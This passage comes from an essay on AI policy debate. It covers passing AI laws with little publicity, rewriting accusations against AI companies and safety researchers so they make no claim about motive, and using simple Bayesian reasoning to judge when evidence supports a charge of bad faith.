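Another suggestion is to pass AI laws with little publicity, which gives party leaders less reason to take sides. In 2021 Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias called the bipartisan work that American legislators do on subjects that get little attention "Secret Congress". Research by the political scientist Frances Lee partly supports the idea. She found that senators divided more sharply by party over issues that presidents took up, even those that had little to do with ideology.

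But low attention also helps organized interests. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argued that business usually gets its way on technical questions that voters ignore, because politicians depend on its expertise and hear from few others. The proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws is a warning for safety advocates, since it passed the House inside a much larger bill before publicity helped defeat it.

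By the end of 2026, advocates could no longer pursue a ban or a national licensing system quietly. A quiet approach might still work for less visible measures, such as funding for government testing or a standard form for reporting incidents. Those measures would be useful, but companies have little reason to fight them in public or in private.

### Removing motive from an accusation

Critics can be harsh without claiming to know what their opponents secretly want. The first accusation in the table is invented. The second begins with Marc Andreessen's charge that AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers" and adds an invented sentence. Each rewritten version keeps the factual charge.

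| Original accusation | Without the claim about motive |
|---|---|
| Anthropic never meant its promise to pause. It used the promise to lure idealists, then dropped it out of greed. | Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not meet its own safety standards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, so people who joined because of it can no longer rely on it. |
| AI safety experts are paid to be doomers. They invent disasters to keep their grants. | Much of the money for AI safety has come from donors who already thought AI could cause a catastrophe. Researchers who decide that the danger is small may find it harder to get another grant. |

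The new versions are still uncomfortable for their targets, but readers can check them by comparing Anthropic's old and new policies, or by finding out what happened to the grants of researchers who changed their minds. Anthropic can also respond by explaining why it thought a promise to stop unilaterally no longer made sense, and safety researchers can point out that AI companies pay people who believe AI is safe.

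Toning down an accusation of bad faith loses useful information if the accusation was true. A company that broke a promise because of competition might keep one that also bound its competitors, but a company that never meant its promise will probably break the next one too. Motive therefore matters for coordination, and critics should be able to discuss it when they have evidence.

### When evidence supports a claim about motive

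The evidence has to be more likely if the person acted in bad faith than if they acted in good faith. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a company's safety pledge was insincere. The company then drops the pledge under pressure from competitors. If 90 percent of insincere companies would do that, but so would 60 percent of sincere ones, the chance of insincerity rises only to 60 percent:

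0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60

Now suppose that, instead, someone finds an internal message saying that the pledge was only for show. Such a message might turn up at 20 percent of insincere companies and 1 percent of sincere ones. The chance of insincerity rises to about 95 percent:

0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 0.95

Profit alone is weak evidence of bad faith, because sincere people also earn money from their beliefs. Disagreement is even weaker evidence, since *Why They Disagree* traced most disputes over existential risk to beliefs about causes and the future, on which honest people can differ. David Sacks's charge that Anthropic was using fear as a strategy relied mainly on what the company stood to gain. Helen Toner had more evidence when she said that Altman had misled OpenAI's board, because she had served on it, though she was also a party to the dispute.

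A critic who calls a statement a lie has to show both that it is false and that the speaker knew it was. Someone who misdescribes a bill's shutdown rule, for example, may have read an old draft. An honest mistake becomes much less likely if they repeat the claim after seeing the correction.

There was strong evidence of deception in the tobacco case, where the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the main American cigarette companies had misled the public for decades. She relied heavily on internal documents that contradicted the companies' statements. But most of those documents became public only in the 1990s, about forty years after researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer. A strict standard of proof therefore favours whoever controls the records. Whistleblower protection and compulsory disclosure can bring such evidence out sooner, and critics can demand both without first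 proving bad faith.
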